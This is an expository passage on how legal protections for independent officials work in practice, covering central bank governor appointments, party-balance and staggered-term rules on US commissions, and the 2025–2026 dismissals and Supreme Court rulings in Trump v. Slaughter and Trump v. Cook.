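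Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, avoided some of this difficulty by examining how governors were chosen. They collected information on 316 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020 and gave each governor a score from 0 to 1. The score is the average of six yes-or-no judgments:

- whether the governor had no recent job, shared ideology or family link that tied them to the government
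- whether the succession was free of signs of political motives, such as a predecessor who had been forced out
- whether the governor had a doctorate in economics or finance
- whether the governor had enough senior professional experience
- whether the international press treated the appointment as nonpolitical
- whether academic experts from the country considered the governor independent at the time

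The average score was 0.50. A governor who scored one standard deviation lower than another had about a 39% higher risk of leaving before the end of the term.

From the late 1990s many countries strengthened the laws that protect their central banks, but the governors' scores hardly changed. Ioannidou and colleagues found no relationship between legal independence and independent appointments, even for reforms to governors' appointment, term and dismissal alone. In countries that had given the central bank more control over policy or its own finances, stronger protection for the governor went with more political appointments. The exceptions were countries under outside pressure, such as those applying to join the European Union or those with an International Monetary Fund support program.

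This closely matches the finding on European regulators. As an office becomes more powerful and its holder harder to dismiss, the government cares more about who holds it. Ioannidou and colleagues connect this pattern with what the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson called the "seesaw effect" in 2008. If a reform removes one means of control but leaves the balance of political power unchanged, politicians look for another.

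Acemoglu and his co-authors also argued that central bank reform works only where constraints on politicians are moderate. Where constraints are very weak, a government can ignore the new law or get around it. Where they are already strong, courts, legislatures and voters prevent most of the abuses the law was meant to stop, so it changes little. Where they are moderate, the law can make a difference because a government is tempted to interfere but would face some consequences for breaking a written rule.

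Choosing a political governor did seem to have consequences. Governors with higher scores at appointment had lower inflation during their terms and were less likely to face a currency or sovereign debt crisis. Experts also judged that these governors had behaved more independently in office. But the same experts rated both the appointment and the behaviour in one survey, so knowing how a governor turned out may have affected how they remembered the appointment. A score at appointment can also be inaccurate for an individual. Yannis Stournaras left the post of finance minister in 2014 to head the Bank of Greece, which counts against him under the first criterion. Prosecutors later brought a case against his wife, who was eventually found not guilty, and many people saw the case as an attempt to make him resign. If they were right, he was probably more independent than his score suggests, since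 a government has little reason to pressure a governor who already does what it wants.

### Which protections help judges

Judges are the oldest example of officials whom the law protects from the government that appoints them. Several scholars have found that formally independent courts are also more independent in practice, while others have found no link. In 2014 the political scientist James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg tried to explain the disagreement by asking which constitutional protections make courts more independent in practice.

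They found that only the rules on how judges are selected and removed made a difference, and that these worked in combination. Other familiar protections, such as guaranteed salaries, did not. The evidence on regulators helps explain why the combination matters. A strict removal rule keeps a president's loyalists on the bench if the president alone chose them, and having several bodies share the choice does little good if the government can easily dismiss the judges afterwards.

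This conflicts with the results for central banks, where reforms to the same kinds of rules had no visible effect on who became governor. Part of the conflict may arise because the central bank studies looked at appointments, and a removal rule could make governors bolder in office without changing the kind of person governments appoint. The number of members may also matter. A central bank has one governor, while a court has many judges chosen by successive governments, so a government gains much less from one friendly appointment to a court. If that is the explanation, oversight boards with many members should be more like courts than like central bank governors.

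### Whether the rules cause the independence

All these comparisons share a problem because countries choose their own rules. A country that already respects independent officials may find it easy to write that respect into law. Its officials would be secure even without the law, but a researcher who compared it with other countries would attribute their security to the law.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 50 countries respect their regulators and dismiss 10% of them early, while another 50 do not and dismiss 40%. Suppose that insulation rules have no effect, and that 40 of the respectful countries adopt them but only 15 of the others do. The average rate of early dismissal will be about 18% in the countries with rules and 33% in those without, so the rules will appear to cut dismissals almost in half.

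The error can also make rules look worse than they are. Distrusted governments have the most to gain from a credible promise, so they may be the keenest to adopt strong rules. If 40 of the disrespectful countries and 15 of the respectful ones adopt them, the figures become about 32% with the rules and 17% without, which makes useless rules look harmful. The same pattern could hide the effect of rules that gave real protection.

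In Western Europe, strong formal independence for regulators seems at least as likely to be a response to political interference as a product of law-abiding politics. Ennser-Jedenastik found that agencies had more formal independence in countries where the rule of law was weaker. Gilardi and Maggetti report that median formal independence is much higher in Italy than in Germany, a difference that few people would attribute to a tradition of less political interference in Italy. It is therefore hard to dismiss the protection that Ennser-Jedenastik found for chief executives with opposition ties as a side effect of law-abiding politics. But the same reasoning weakens his finding about friendly appointments, because countries where political appointments were already common may have adopted strong rules to reassure investors.

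He tried to deal with this by comparing agencies within the same country, where the national habit is roughly constant, and still found the link between formal independence and friendly appointments. That helps, but a government may give stronger protection to the agencies it cares about most and also take more care to put friends in charge of them. Ioannidou and colleagues instead used only the part of each country's legal reform that could be predicted from reforms elsewhere in its region, since a country's own habits should have little influence on what its neighbors do. The method fails if the neighbors also influence appointments in some other way, for instance if a belief in technocratic central banking spreads through the region along with the laws. A belief like that would probably make the laws look more effective than they are, but the researchers still found no effect on appointments.

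### Where the three literatures agree and clash

Across studies of regulators, central banks and courts, the effect of a written rule depends on the politics around it. Veto players strengthen the rules that protect regulators, and outside pressure from the European Union or the International Monetary Fund discourages political appointments at central banks. A statute can also understate independence. In the comparison of legal scores with governors' scores, governors in Britain, Australia and Switzerland were far more independent than their laws would predict, while those in Bolivia and Venezuela fell furthest below what their laws would predict.

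The clearest disagreement is about the effect of strong political constraints. Maggetti found that formal independence works together with many veto players, while Acemoglu and his co-authors expect a legal reform to add little where constraints are already strong. Both could be right, since the first claim is about how independent an agency is and the second is about how much a reform changes an outcome such as inflation. But the two views imply different advice for a country with strong courts and coalition governments that is deciding whether to add another insulation rule.

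Almost none of this research deals with pressure from the regulated companies. Ennser-Jedenastik raises the possibility that companies can more easily capture agencies that are more independent from politicians, but he has no data on it. Maggetti measured independence from industry for the 16 regulators he studied and found that the most independent were those that worked closely with their counterparts elsewhere in Europe. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that such contacts, which do not require longer terms in statute, give a regulator expertise and allies that do not come from the companies it supervises.

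## Staggered terms and party-balance rules on US commissions

Most of the officials in the European and central bank comparisons held their posts alone. An American commission has several members, so a president who wants control of it usually has to fill its seats one at a time. Political scientists' membership records, which go back about a century, show how long this takes.

### How long presidents wait for a majority

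Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, expected to find that staggered terms hardly slowed presidents down. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had relaxed its limits on owning both newspapers and television stations, not long after President George W. Bush filled three of its seats. Devins and Lewis suspected that commissioners resigned so often that any president could soon fill as many. They examined 12 commissions during the first terms of presidents from Warren Harding to Bush, recording when members of the president's party became a majority and when the president had personally appointed a majority.

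| What the president obtained | Average wait |
|---|---|
| A party majority, after a president of the same party | 1–2 months |
| A party majority, after a president of the other party | 13–14 months |
| A party majority, under Clinton and George W. Bush | about 20 months |
| A majority of the president's own appointees | 26 months |

A president who takes over from the other party waits more than a year for a party majority on a commission. That is about what the staggering formula predicts for a five-seat board that already has two members from the president's party, which is 12 months with five-year terms or 17 months with seven-year terms.

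That agreement is partly luck, because real commissions depart from the formula in ways that offset each other. Some commissioners leave early, which shortens the wait. But outgoing presidents tend to give their allies the longest remaining terms, so the first seats to open often belong to the new president's party, and filling them does not change the balance. Commissions had about twice as many vacancies after a change of party as after a handover within one party, but the extra vacancies were in seats that the new president's party already held. After a change of party, the new president's opponents also stayed longer, leaving about four and a half months before their terms ended, compared with 11 months for members of the president's own party.

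Clinton and Bush both took over from the other party, and their 20 months were well above the average for such presidents. Devins and Lewis attribute this to the growing distance between the parties. A commissioner who resigns early now lets a determined opponent fill the seat, and by Bush's first term the average commissioner was leaving only two months early. Senators had also become slower to confirm nominees. This evidence suggests that staggered terms work as their designers intended, and that they worked better in 2004 than in 1954.

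### What a party majority came to mean

The delay matters less if the president has more control once it ends. Before about 1980, both parties contained liberals and conservatives, so a Republican president could still lose votes on a commission with a Republican majority. That changed as the parties moved apart. Devins and Lewis conclude that polarization makes it harder for a new president to take control of a commission but makes the commission more obedient afterwards.

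The first half of that conclusion rests on their own data. They call the second half "more impressionistic", and the support for it is mixed. At the National Labor Relations Board, for example, boards under Nixon, Ford and Carter ruled against employers about 80% of the time, while the board Reagan appointed did so about half the time. If unions took only their strongest cases to Reagan's board, its policy probably shifted more than these figures suggest.

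Their evidence from the Supreme Court is weaker. The solicitor general argues there for the administration, and commissions sometimes disagree with its position. Among cases involving four commissions, the solicitor general and the commission filed competing briefs in two of 68 cases in the 1970s and in none of 157 between 1995 and 2004. If two competing briefs fell at random among these 225 cases, both would land in the 1970s about 9% of the time, so the decline could be chance. The lack of competing briefs also doesn't show that commissions agreed with the administration, since Devins and Lewis report that the Clinton and Bush administrations prevented two commissions from giving the Court their own views.

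### The power to name the chair

A president can change who runs a commission long before gaining a majority. At the FTC, the FCC, the labor board and several others, the president can make any sitting member the chair without a Senate vote. The chair usually directs the staff and has the most influence over what comes up for a vote. A chair whose party is in the minority cannot adopt new rules over the majority's opposition, but may be able to slow or shelve work the majority wants. A new president's first effect on a commission may therefore be to delay or stop some of its work, which would not show up in a count of its votes.

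A new president's party can also gain a majority sooner if the old chair resigns from the commission after the president names a new one. Lina Khan's departure from the FTC turned a three-to-two Democratic majority into an even split within weeks of the 2025 inauguration.

Researchers have studied the chair's power less than the power of majorities. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC under Clinton, said he "naturally" preferred the White House to approve of his agenda. Devins and Lewis also cite the political scientists Dan Wood and Richard Waterman, who studied seven agencies under Carter and Reagan and found that changes of leadership were the most frequent cause of changes in what agencies did. But some of those agencies had a single head, who has more freedom than a chair with four colleagues.

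The power is also weaker where the Senate must confirm the chair. In 2007 Bush's nominee to head the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew when it became clear that he would not be confirmed. His withdrawal left one of the commission's three seats vacant, and the commission could not issue new rules.

### Nominal members of the other party

Congress has written party-balance rules since at least 1882, when it created a five-member commission to keep polygamists in Utah from voting and allowed no party more than three of its seats. More than half of federal multimember agencies now have such a rule. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) found no reported case of a president openly breaking one.

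But presidents can obey the rule without accepting much disagreement, because a typical statute does not say who should get the seats their own party cannot fill. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee criticized presidents of both parties for avoiding "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other one. James Quello, whom Nixon appointed to the FCC as a Democrat, had donated $1,100 to Nixon's reelection campaign. Eisenhower gave a Democratic seat on the FTC to a man whose main credential as a Democrat, according to the report, was that his father had run for vice president in 1908.

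A president could also fill these seats with sympathetic independents, but this is rare. Feinstein and Hemel counted seven independents among 216 appointments to seats that the president's own party could not take, and most of the seven had ties to the other party. Sitting members can also change their registration. At the Commission on Civil Rights, which has no regulatory power, two Republican members re-registered as independents in 2003 and 2004, and George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. The Justice Department approved, reasoning that only the members' party affiliation at the time of the new appointment mattered.

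### Estimating what appointees believe

To find out whether people like Quello were typical, researchers need a measure of ideology that does not depend on party labels. They can build one from campaign donations, because federal law requires campaigns to disclose their donors. The political scientist Adam Bonica used more than 130 million donations to place donors and candidates on a single scale. Donors are close together on the scale if they give to similar candidates, as are candidates who get money from similar donors. People who both give and receive donations link the two groups. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal to 2 for the most conservative, and one point equals one standard deviation among donors. For members of Congress, the scores correlate at 0.92 with scores based on their votes.

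Feinstein and Hemel found scores for 578 of the 722 people whom presidents appointed to 23 party-balanced agencies between 1979 and 2014. They compared each president's appointees from his own party with those from the other party.

An ambitious lawyer might donate strategically to look like a loyal Republican. Feinstein and Hemel tested for this at the FCC by comparing commissioners' donations in the eight years before and after their appointment, and found only slight, inconsistent changes. Two other problems are harder to dismiss. The one-fifth of appointees who have no score may be less partisan than the rest, which would make the measured gap between the parties too large. Someone who gives only to fellow Democrats will also score as a typical Democrat even if they disagree with most Democrats about the industry their commission regulates.

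### How the gap grew

| President | Own-party appointees | Other-party appointees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (from 1979) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reagan | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clinton | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| George W. Bush | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Obama (to 2014) | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The old objection was once fair, since the average Democrat Reagan appointed was a centrist. But from 2000 to 2014, Democratic appointees had almost the same ideology scores whether a Republican or a Democratic president chose them, and so did Republican appointees. The estimate for Carter is uncertain because it rests on only 20 people, but the rise since Reagan is well beyond what chance would explain.

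Feinstein and Hemel also looked at senior posts without a party-balance rule, because a wider gap between the parties does not by itself show that the rule made a difference. Obama's appointees to those posts clustered around his own position. His appointees to party-balanced agencies formed a liberal cluster and an only slightly smaller conservative one. He would presumably not have chosen so many conservatives if he had been free to appoint Democrats.

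Feinstein and Hemel think presidents stopped finding friendly members of the other party to appoint because few liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats with the right expertise were left by the 1990s. Devins and Lewis put more weight on opposition senators, who delay a president's nominees until he accepts a loyal member of their party. After 1980 the Senate confirmed 48% of commissioners within two days of confirming another nominee, up from 24%, which suggests that the parties were trading seats in packages.

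Two tests suggest that a shortage of candidates, rather than senators, explains the gap. If senators were responsible, the gap should be wider when the opposition controls the Senate, but it is not. In November 2013 the Senate also took away the minority's power to block nominees to these agencies, yet Obama's Republican appointees over the next year were, if anything, slightly more conservative. But one year is a short time, and the habit of letting the opposition's leaders suggest names could easily have continued after the voting rule behind it changed.

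The written rule may not be essential either. The labor board follows a party-balance tradition dating from the Eisenhower years but has no statute requiring it. Even so, its other-party appointees scored much like those at agencies with such a statute. Vermeule's account of conventions would predict this, although the comparison since 2000 rests on only six people.

Donations help show what kind of people presidents appoint, but they don't show how appointees vote once they owe a president their job. The best evidence on votes comes from the legal scholar Daniel Ho, who analyzed about 100,000 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006. Party strongly predicted how commissioners voted, even among Democrats and Republicans appointed by presidents of the same party. The three most liberal commissioners in his data were Democrats appointed by Republican presidents, so at the FCC, at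 least, owing their job to a Republican did not make these members vote like Republicans.

Even genuine opponents may not hold a new president back for long, because party-balance rules shorten the wait for a majority. If Obama had been free to fill all five seats on the Securities and Exchange Commission with Democrats, Trump would have had to wait until June 2019 for a Republican majority, since one term ends each June. With the rule, he needed to replace only one Democrat.

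### Deadlock and lost quorums

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, takes party balance further. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it needs four votes to open an investigation or approve a penalty. Its members choose their own chair each year, so a president cannot gain influence by picking one. These rules prevent the party in power from turning the regulator against its opponents, but they also let three members block any case. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that critics have long called the agency ineffective because its deliberations so often end in partisan deadlock. Deadlock favors the accused campaign, which goes unpunished.

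The commission has also had too few members to act. At the end of 2007, none of its members had Senate confirmation for a regular term. Democrats objected to one Republican nominee, Hans von Spakovsky, and Republicans would not let the other nominees through without him. The party-balance rule directly caused this standoff by encouraging senators to treat the seats as a package.

It had much less to do with the longer shutdown of the Federal Election Commission that began in spring 2025. Two Republican commissioners had resigned and President Trump had fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left later that year, leaving only two Democrats. Trump could have nominated Republicans at once but named none until February 2026, and a Republican Senate then took until December to schedule a vote. By then more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and about a third were close to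 the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Even if the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have two members from each party, and all four will have to agree before it can penalize anyone.

Devins now puts less weight on design than he and Lewis did in 2008. In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (2026), he argues that Congress has largely acquiesced in presidential control and that political bargaining matters more than the statutes' provisions. The shutdown supports his argument, since the statute reserved seats for both parties but those with the power to fill them did not hurry to do so.

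### When both parties favor the industry

Party balance can also help a commission resist pressure from a business it regulates, but only if the parties disagree about that business. They do at the labor board. If an industry has supporters in both parties, however, a balanced commission could still have no member who wants strict regulation.

The closest thing to a test of party-balance rules is a 1964 study by Stuart Nagel and Martin Lubin, which Feinstein and Hemel describe. Nagel and Lubin counted how often each member of seven commissions sided with consumers, investors, workers or small firms against larger businesses in decisions from 1936, 1946 and 1956. Among commissioners appointed by Republican presidents, 64% of the Democrats did so more often than their agency's average, compared with 33% of the Republicans. Reserving seats for the other party therefore probably brought in some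 people who were tougher on business.

But Nagel and Lubin compared commissioners only with their own colleagues. On a commission where everyone favored the railroads, some members would still score above the average. Ho's method has a similar limit because it depends on disagreement. His data contained 172 dissents and concurrences per commissioner at the FCC, but 12 at the FTC, six at the Securities and Exchange Commission and three at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unanimous votes might mean that most cases are easy, or that both parties' members share the industry's outlook, and researchers can't tell which from votes alone. They would need an outside standard, such as how another regulator treated the same companies.

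Discussion can also strengthen the views a group already shares. In an early experiment, students in Paris who began with mildly favorable views of President de Gaulle viewed him more favorably after talking to each other. Commissioners who all start out mildly sympathetic to an industry might likewise become more sympathetic as they talk. This seems less likely in mixed groups. Judges on American appeals courts vote along political lines much less when a panel includes appointees of both parties. Commissioners also hear from outsiders, but if only the industry is organized, most of those outsiders will work for it.

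The FEC is an extreme case because politicians choose its members and it polices their parties' campaigns. If Republicans and Democrats both prefer weak enforcement, an equal number of each will not produce strict enforcement.

### Lines of balance for a private board

Balancing members by party would be of little use on most company boards, because party seldom predicts how directors will vote on company business. A private board would need to balance its members along some other line that does predict disagreement. The American record also suggests letting each side choose its own members. A chief executive who must appoint one critic of the company has an incentive to pick the mildest one available, much as Nixon picked Quello.

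Some private boards also divide seats equally between two sides. In the United States, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 requires employers and unions to have equal representation on the boards that run their joint benefit funds, with an impartial umpire to resolve deadlocks. In Germany, a 1976 law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, the shareholders' side can choose one, and the chair has a second vote in a tie, so the shareholders' side can win any vote if it stays united. Both laws provide a way to break deadlocks, which the FEC lacks.

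Neither arrangement is designed to protect outsiders. The owners and workers of a polluting factory may both want to keep it open, just as two parties may both favor an industry. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, comes closer by dividing its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. Still, Greenpeace International, one of the council's founding members, gave up its membership in 2018 because it no longer trusted the council to apply its standards consistently.

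## Removal protection tested by court rulings and dismissals

Staggered terms and party-balance rules slow a president down only if members can serve out their terms, which depends on removal protection. Legislatures rarely take this protection away, so researchers seldom see the same board with and without it. The Supreme Court created one such case in 2010, when it ended the protection at one board and left it in place at others.

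### An audit regulator loses its protection

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals, to police the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members to staggered five-year terms, and at first it could dismiss them only for "good cause shown". In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck that protection down. It objected to two layers of protection, since the president could not freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners, and they could not freely dismiss the board's members. The rest of the statute survived, so from June 2010 the SEC could dismiss a member for any reason.

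Neither President Obama nor his SEC had objected to the board's independence. A regulated business brought the challenge, and the government's lawyers defended the board. Jones and colleagues could treat the ruling as a natural experiment because it did not arise from a dispute between the board and its appointer.

The study measured how often members left before their terms ended. Early departures might have become more common everywhere after 2010, so it compared the change at the board with the change at seven similar boards that kept their removal protection, including the National Labor Relations Board, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change at the similar boards to estimate what would have happened without the ruling and treats any remaining change as the ruling's effect.

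| October 2002 to March 2023 | Completed terms | Early departures before the ruling | Early departures after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting oversight board | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Seven boards that kept protection | 116 | 7 | 15 |

For a rough estimate, early departures at the comparison boards rose from 7 to 15, a factor of 2.1. If the accounting board had followed the same trend, its early departures would have risen from 2 to about 4.3. It had 7, which is 63% more. The full model, which also accounts for how long each member had served, gives an increase of between 35% and 77%, depending on the controls. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval around the lowest one runs from a risk almost 80% lower to one more than eight times as high.

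An average over 13 years also obscures when the departures happened. Early departures followed a similar pattern in both groups until the autumn of 2020. Between November 2020 and March 2023, all five members of the accounting board left early, compared with two members of the seven other boards combined. When Jones and colleagues divided the data into periods of roughly four years, counting from the ruling, they found no effect from June 2010 to May 2018. From June 2018 to March 2023, the risk of early departure was 373% higher than expected from the comparison boards (4.7 times as high), a statistically significant difference. That period starts in June 2018 because of how they divided the data, and the departures that set the board apart began more than two years later.

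### Why the SEC used its power in 2021

In May 2021 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders publicly urged the SEC's new chair, Gary Gensler, to replace the whole board. They complained that the board's enforcement actions had fallen by 63% under its chair, William Duhnke, and that it had held no advisory meetings in 2019 or 2020. Within days the SEC, which now had a Democratic majority, voted to remove Duhnke and announced plans to replace the other members. The SEC's two Republicans objected that their colleagues had acted without a fair process. But they accepted, citing the 2010 ruling, that the SEC no longer needed cause to remove board members.

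Jones and colleagues conclude that removal protection matters once an agency becomes partisan. In their account, the missing protection made no difference for about a decade after the ruling because both parties wanted the accounting board insulated. When that agreement broke down, nothing else prevented the SEC from removing members. The explanation is plausible, but they have no separate measure of when the board became partisan and infer it from the departures it is meant to explain.

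The statistical result is also weaker than the 373% figure suggests. Several of the five departures probably trace back to one SEC decision, so they are closer to a single event than to five independent ones. Early departure is also a noisy sign of pressure. Jones and colleagues knew the party of 24 members who left early, and half of them left under a president of their own party. Because the study counts departures, it can't detect members who kept their jobs after 2010 by becoming more careful.

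It is unclear how far the result applies to boards that a president appoints. A president might hesitate more than the SEC to dismiss a member, because a replacement needs the Senate's consent and the seat may stay empty, whereas the SEC fills vacancies itself. But a president can act alone, while the SEC needs a majority vote to dismiss anyone.

The SEC's Democrats wanted a board that was tougher on audit firms than the one they replaced, which had a reputation for being friendly to the firms. Losing removal protection clearly made the board less independent of the SEC, which appoints it, but it may also have reduced those firms' influence over the board.

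### William Humphrey and 90 years of acceptance

William Humphrey, the commissioner whose case established removal protection, had a similar reputation. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* that Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925 after losing a Senate race. His main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, and perhaps close ties to Northwest lumber companies, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933, wanting a commissioner who would support the New Deal.

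Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win in court. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had held that the president could dismiss a postmaster even though a statute required the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the justices unanimously held that this precedent did not cover the FTC, because its work of filling in the details of a law and judging cases under it was partly legislative and partly judicial. They also thought it "quite evident" that people will not stay independent of someone who can dismiss them at will. Humphrey never returned to the commission. He had died before the ruling, which helped his heirs recover his back pay.

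Over the next nine decades Congress wrote similar protections for dozens of agencies. The Supreme Court considered a commission member's dismissal only once more, in 1958, and again ruled for the member. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in *Slaughter*, pointed out that more than a dozen presidents had accepted these protections. Apart from Humphrey's dismissal, the government's lawyers could find almost no presidential objections to them.

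The SEC's commissioners had no written protection and were about as secure as members who had it, so this record does not show that the statutes kept members in office. The dismissals that followed two later Supreme Court rulings are better evidence. In 2020 and 2021 the Court struck down removal protection at two agencies with a single head, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. President Biden then dismissed the heads of the housing agency and the Social Security Administration, which had a similar structure. He evidently wanted to replace both officials but did so only after the Court had ruled, which suggests that a statute could restrain a president who regarded it as binding.

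### The dismissals of 2025

President Trump began dismissing officials in January 2025 without waiting for a court ruling. On his third day back in office, he told three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy, to resign or be fired. He then fired two Democrats on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission who, like the three board members, had no removal protection.

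At about the same time, the president fired Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, who did have statutory protection from removal. She did not receive the notice and hearing that the statute also required, and a White House official attributed her dismissal to policy differences. The president also dismissed Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. In March he fired both remaining Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes similar dismissals of Democrats at other agencies, including one responsible for the safety of toys and other products.

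By the summer of 2026, the president had dismissed dozens of officials with removal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of at least eight agencies had sued. This protection doesn't seem to have influenced whom he dismissed, since members with and without it lost their jobs within the same few weeks.

### Winning in the lower courts and losing the seat

Wilcox's case shows that a strong legal claim may not keep an official in office while a lawsuit continues. A district court ordered her reinstatement. In March 2025 a three-judge appeals panel suspended that order, and in April the full appeals court restored it. Two days later Chief Justice John Roberts suspended it again. In May the Supreme Court kept her out of office for the rest of the case because it found that the government would probably show that the labor board exercised considerable executive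 power.

The same order set the Federal Reserve apart as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own historical tradition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. The president had not yet tried to dismiss anyone at the Fed.

Slaughter should have had an even easier case, because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same sentence of the statute. A district judge ordered her reinstatement in July 2025, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order because the Supreme Court had already answered the question. On September 8, Roberts temporarily allowed her removal to stand (Fortune, 2025). Two weeks later, the full Court suspended the reinstatement order and agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The district court had already dismissed Bedoya's claims as moot because he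 had resigned (Mayer Brown, 2026).

The final ruling came 15 months after the dismissals. Even if Slaughter had won, the dispute would have taken up more than a sixth of a seven-year term.

### Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules for businesses, judges cases against them in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. The majority reasoned that these are all executive powers, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. The majority said that rulings since 2010 had left little of *Humphrey's Executor*, and it overruled the rest.

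The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Court did not settle what happens to judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court, or whether the president can directly dismiss officials below the level of commissioner. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

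Roberts's practical argument is that when the president controls an agency, voters know whom to credit if it does well and whom to vote out if it does badly. Voters lose this means of holding the agency accountable if its commissioners don't answer to any elected official. He added that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who as a justice joined the dissent in this case.

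Sotomayor replied that Congress may weigh accountability to the president against stability, expertise and impartiality. She quoted Joseph Story, a justice in the early nineteenth century, who feared that an unlimited power of dismissal would make officials "mere tools and creatures of the president". She also argued that presidents had kept plenty of influence under the old rule. They could choose the FTC's chair, shape its budget and dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties, and the agency's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next.

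If the FTC changed direction with each new president anyway, voters already had someone to hold responsible, so the remedy adds less accountability than the majority claims, and the commission had less independence to lose than the dissent implies. Removal protection mattered most in the months before a new president had a majority on the commission, and for members of the other party, who could stay on afterwards and dissent in public.

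Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it assumed that no president would control them all. He wrote that a company out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Capture would also change, since companies that once cultivated individual commissions would have more reason to seek the president's favor.

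### Why the Federal Reserve was different

The Federal Reserve Board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, so one seat opens every two years. On this schedule, a president who starts with no allies on the board must wait six to eight years to fill four seats, a majority. A president who serves a single four-year term can normally fill only two. Dismissing members would open seats sooner.

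In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) recounts that he said he had cause and accused her of making false statements. The alleged offense was mortgage fraud before she took office. He did not claim a power to dismiss her at will. Cook sued, a district court ordered that she keep her position, and an appeals panel declined to suspend the order. She therefore stayed in office while the case continued, unlike Wilcox and Slaughter.

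The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Cook on the same day that it ruled against Slaughter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, the Court held that the governors' removal protection is constitutional and that a dismissal for cause takes effect only after the governor has had notice and a hearing, which Cook had not been given. Roberts wrote that accepting the government's position would in effect turn the protection into at-will employment, according to the National Constitution Center.

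The majority based the first holding on history, placing the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress chartered those banks in the country's early decades, and they influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. The Court reasoned that the founders knew how much harm even a suspicion of political interference with money could do. This reasoning resembles the credible commitment argument for independent agencies.

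Sotomayor agreed with the result but doubted that the Court could confine this reasoning to central banks. The Federal Reserve also exercises powers that the majority considers executive, such as seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. If harm from political interference justifies protecting the Fed, the same argument could apply to nuclear safety regulators. The historical precedent gives the Court a dividing line but leaves unclear how closely a modern agency must resemble the banks in that precedent.

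Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority in both cases. Not all four dissenters in *Cook* rejected the special treatment of the Federal Reserve. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the president may remove executive officers at will, while Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected mainly to how the Court had handled an early stage of the lawsuit.

Cook's victory is also incomplete because the Court did not decide whether the accusations against her, if true, would be sufficient cause. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* quotes the majority as saying that it "need not fully demarcate the contours of 'cause' today". A president could try again after giving notice, holding a hearing and finding cause, and the strength of the protection would then depend on how judges interpret that word.

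### Acceptance and enforcement

For most of the past century, removal protection held because presidents accepted it. They may have thought the law bound them, feared retaliation or, as Vermeule's account of conventions suggests, felt an obligation that did not depend on the statute. The evidence cannot fully separate these motives, and the labor board's record fits all of them. The political parties had fought over the board's decisions for decades, yet none of its members left early in the 20 years that Jones and colleagues studied.

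The protection failed in 2025 under different conditions, when a president openly defied it and the highest court would not enforce it. Such rules can still have some value against a determined appointer, because the lower courts repeatedly ordered members back to work. The administration was also acting after 15 years of rulings that had narrowed *Humphrey's Executor*. A president who expected the Court to uphold that precedent might have decided differently.

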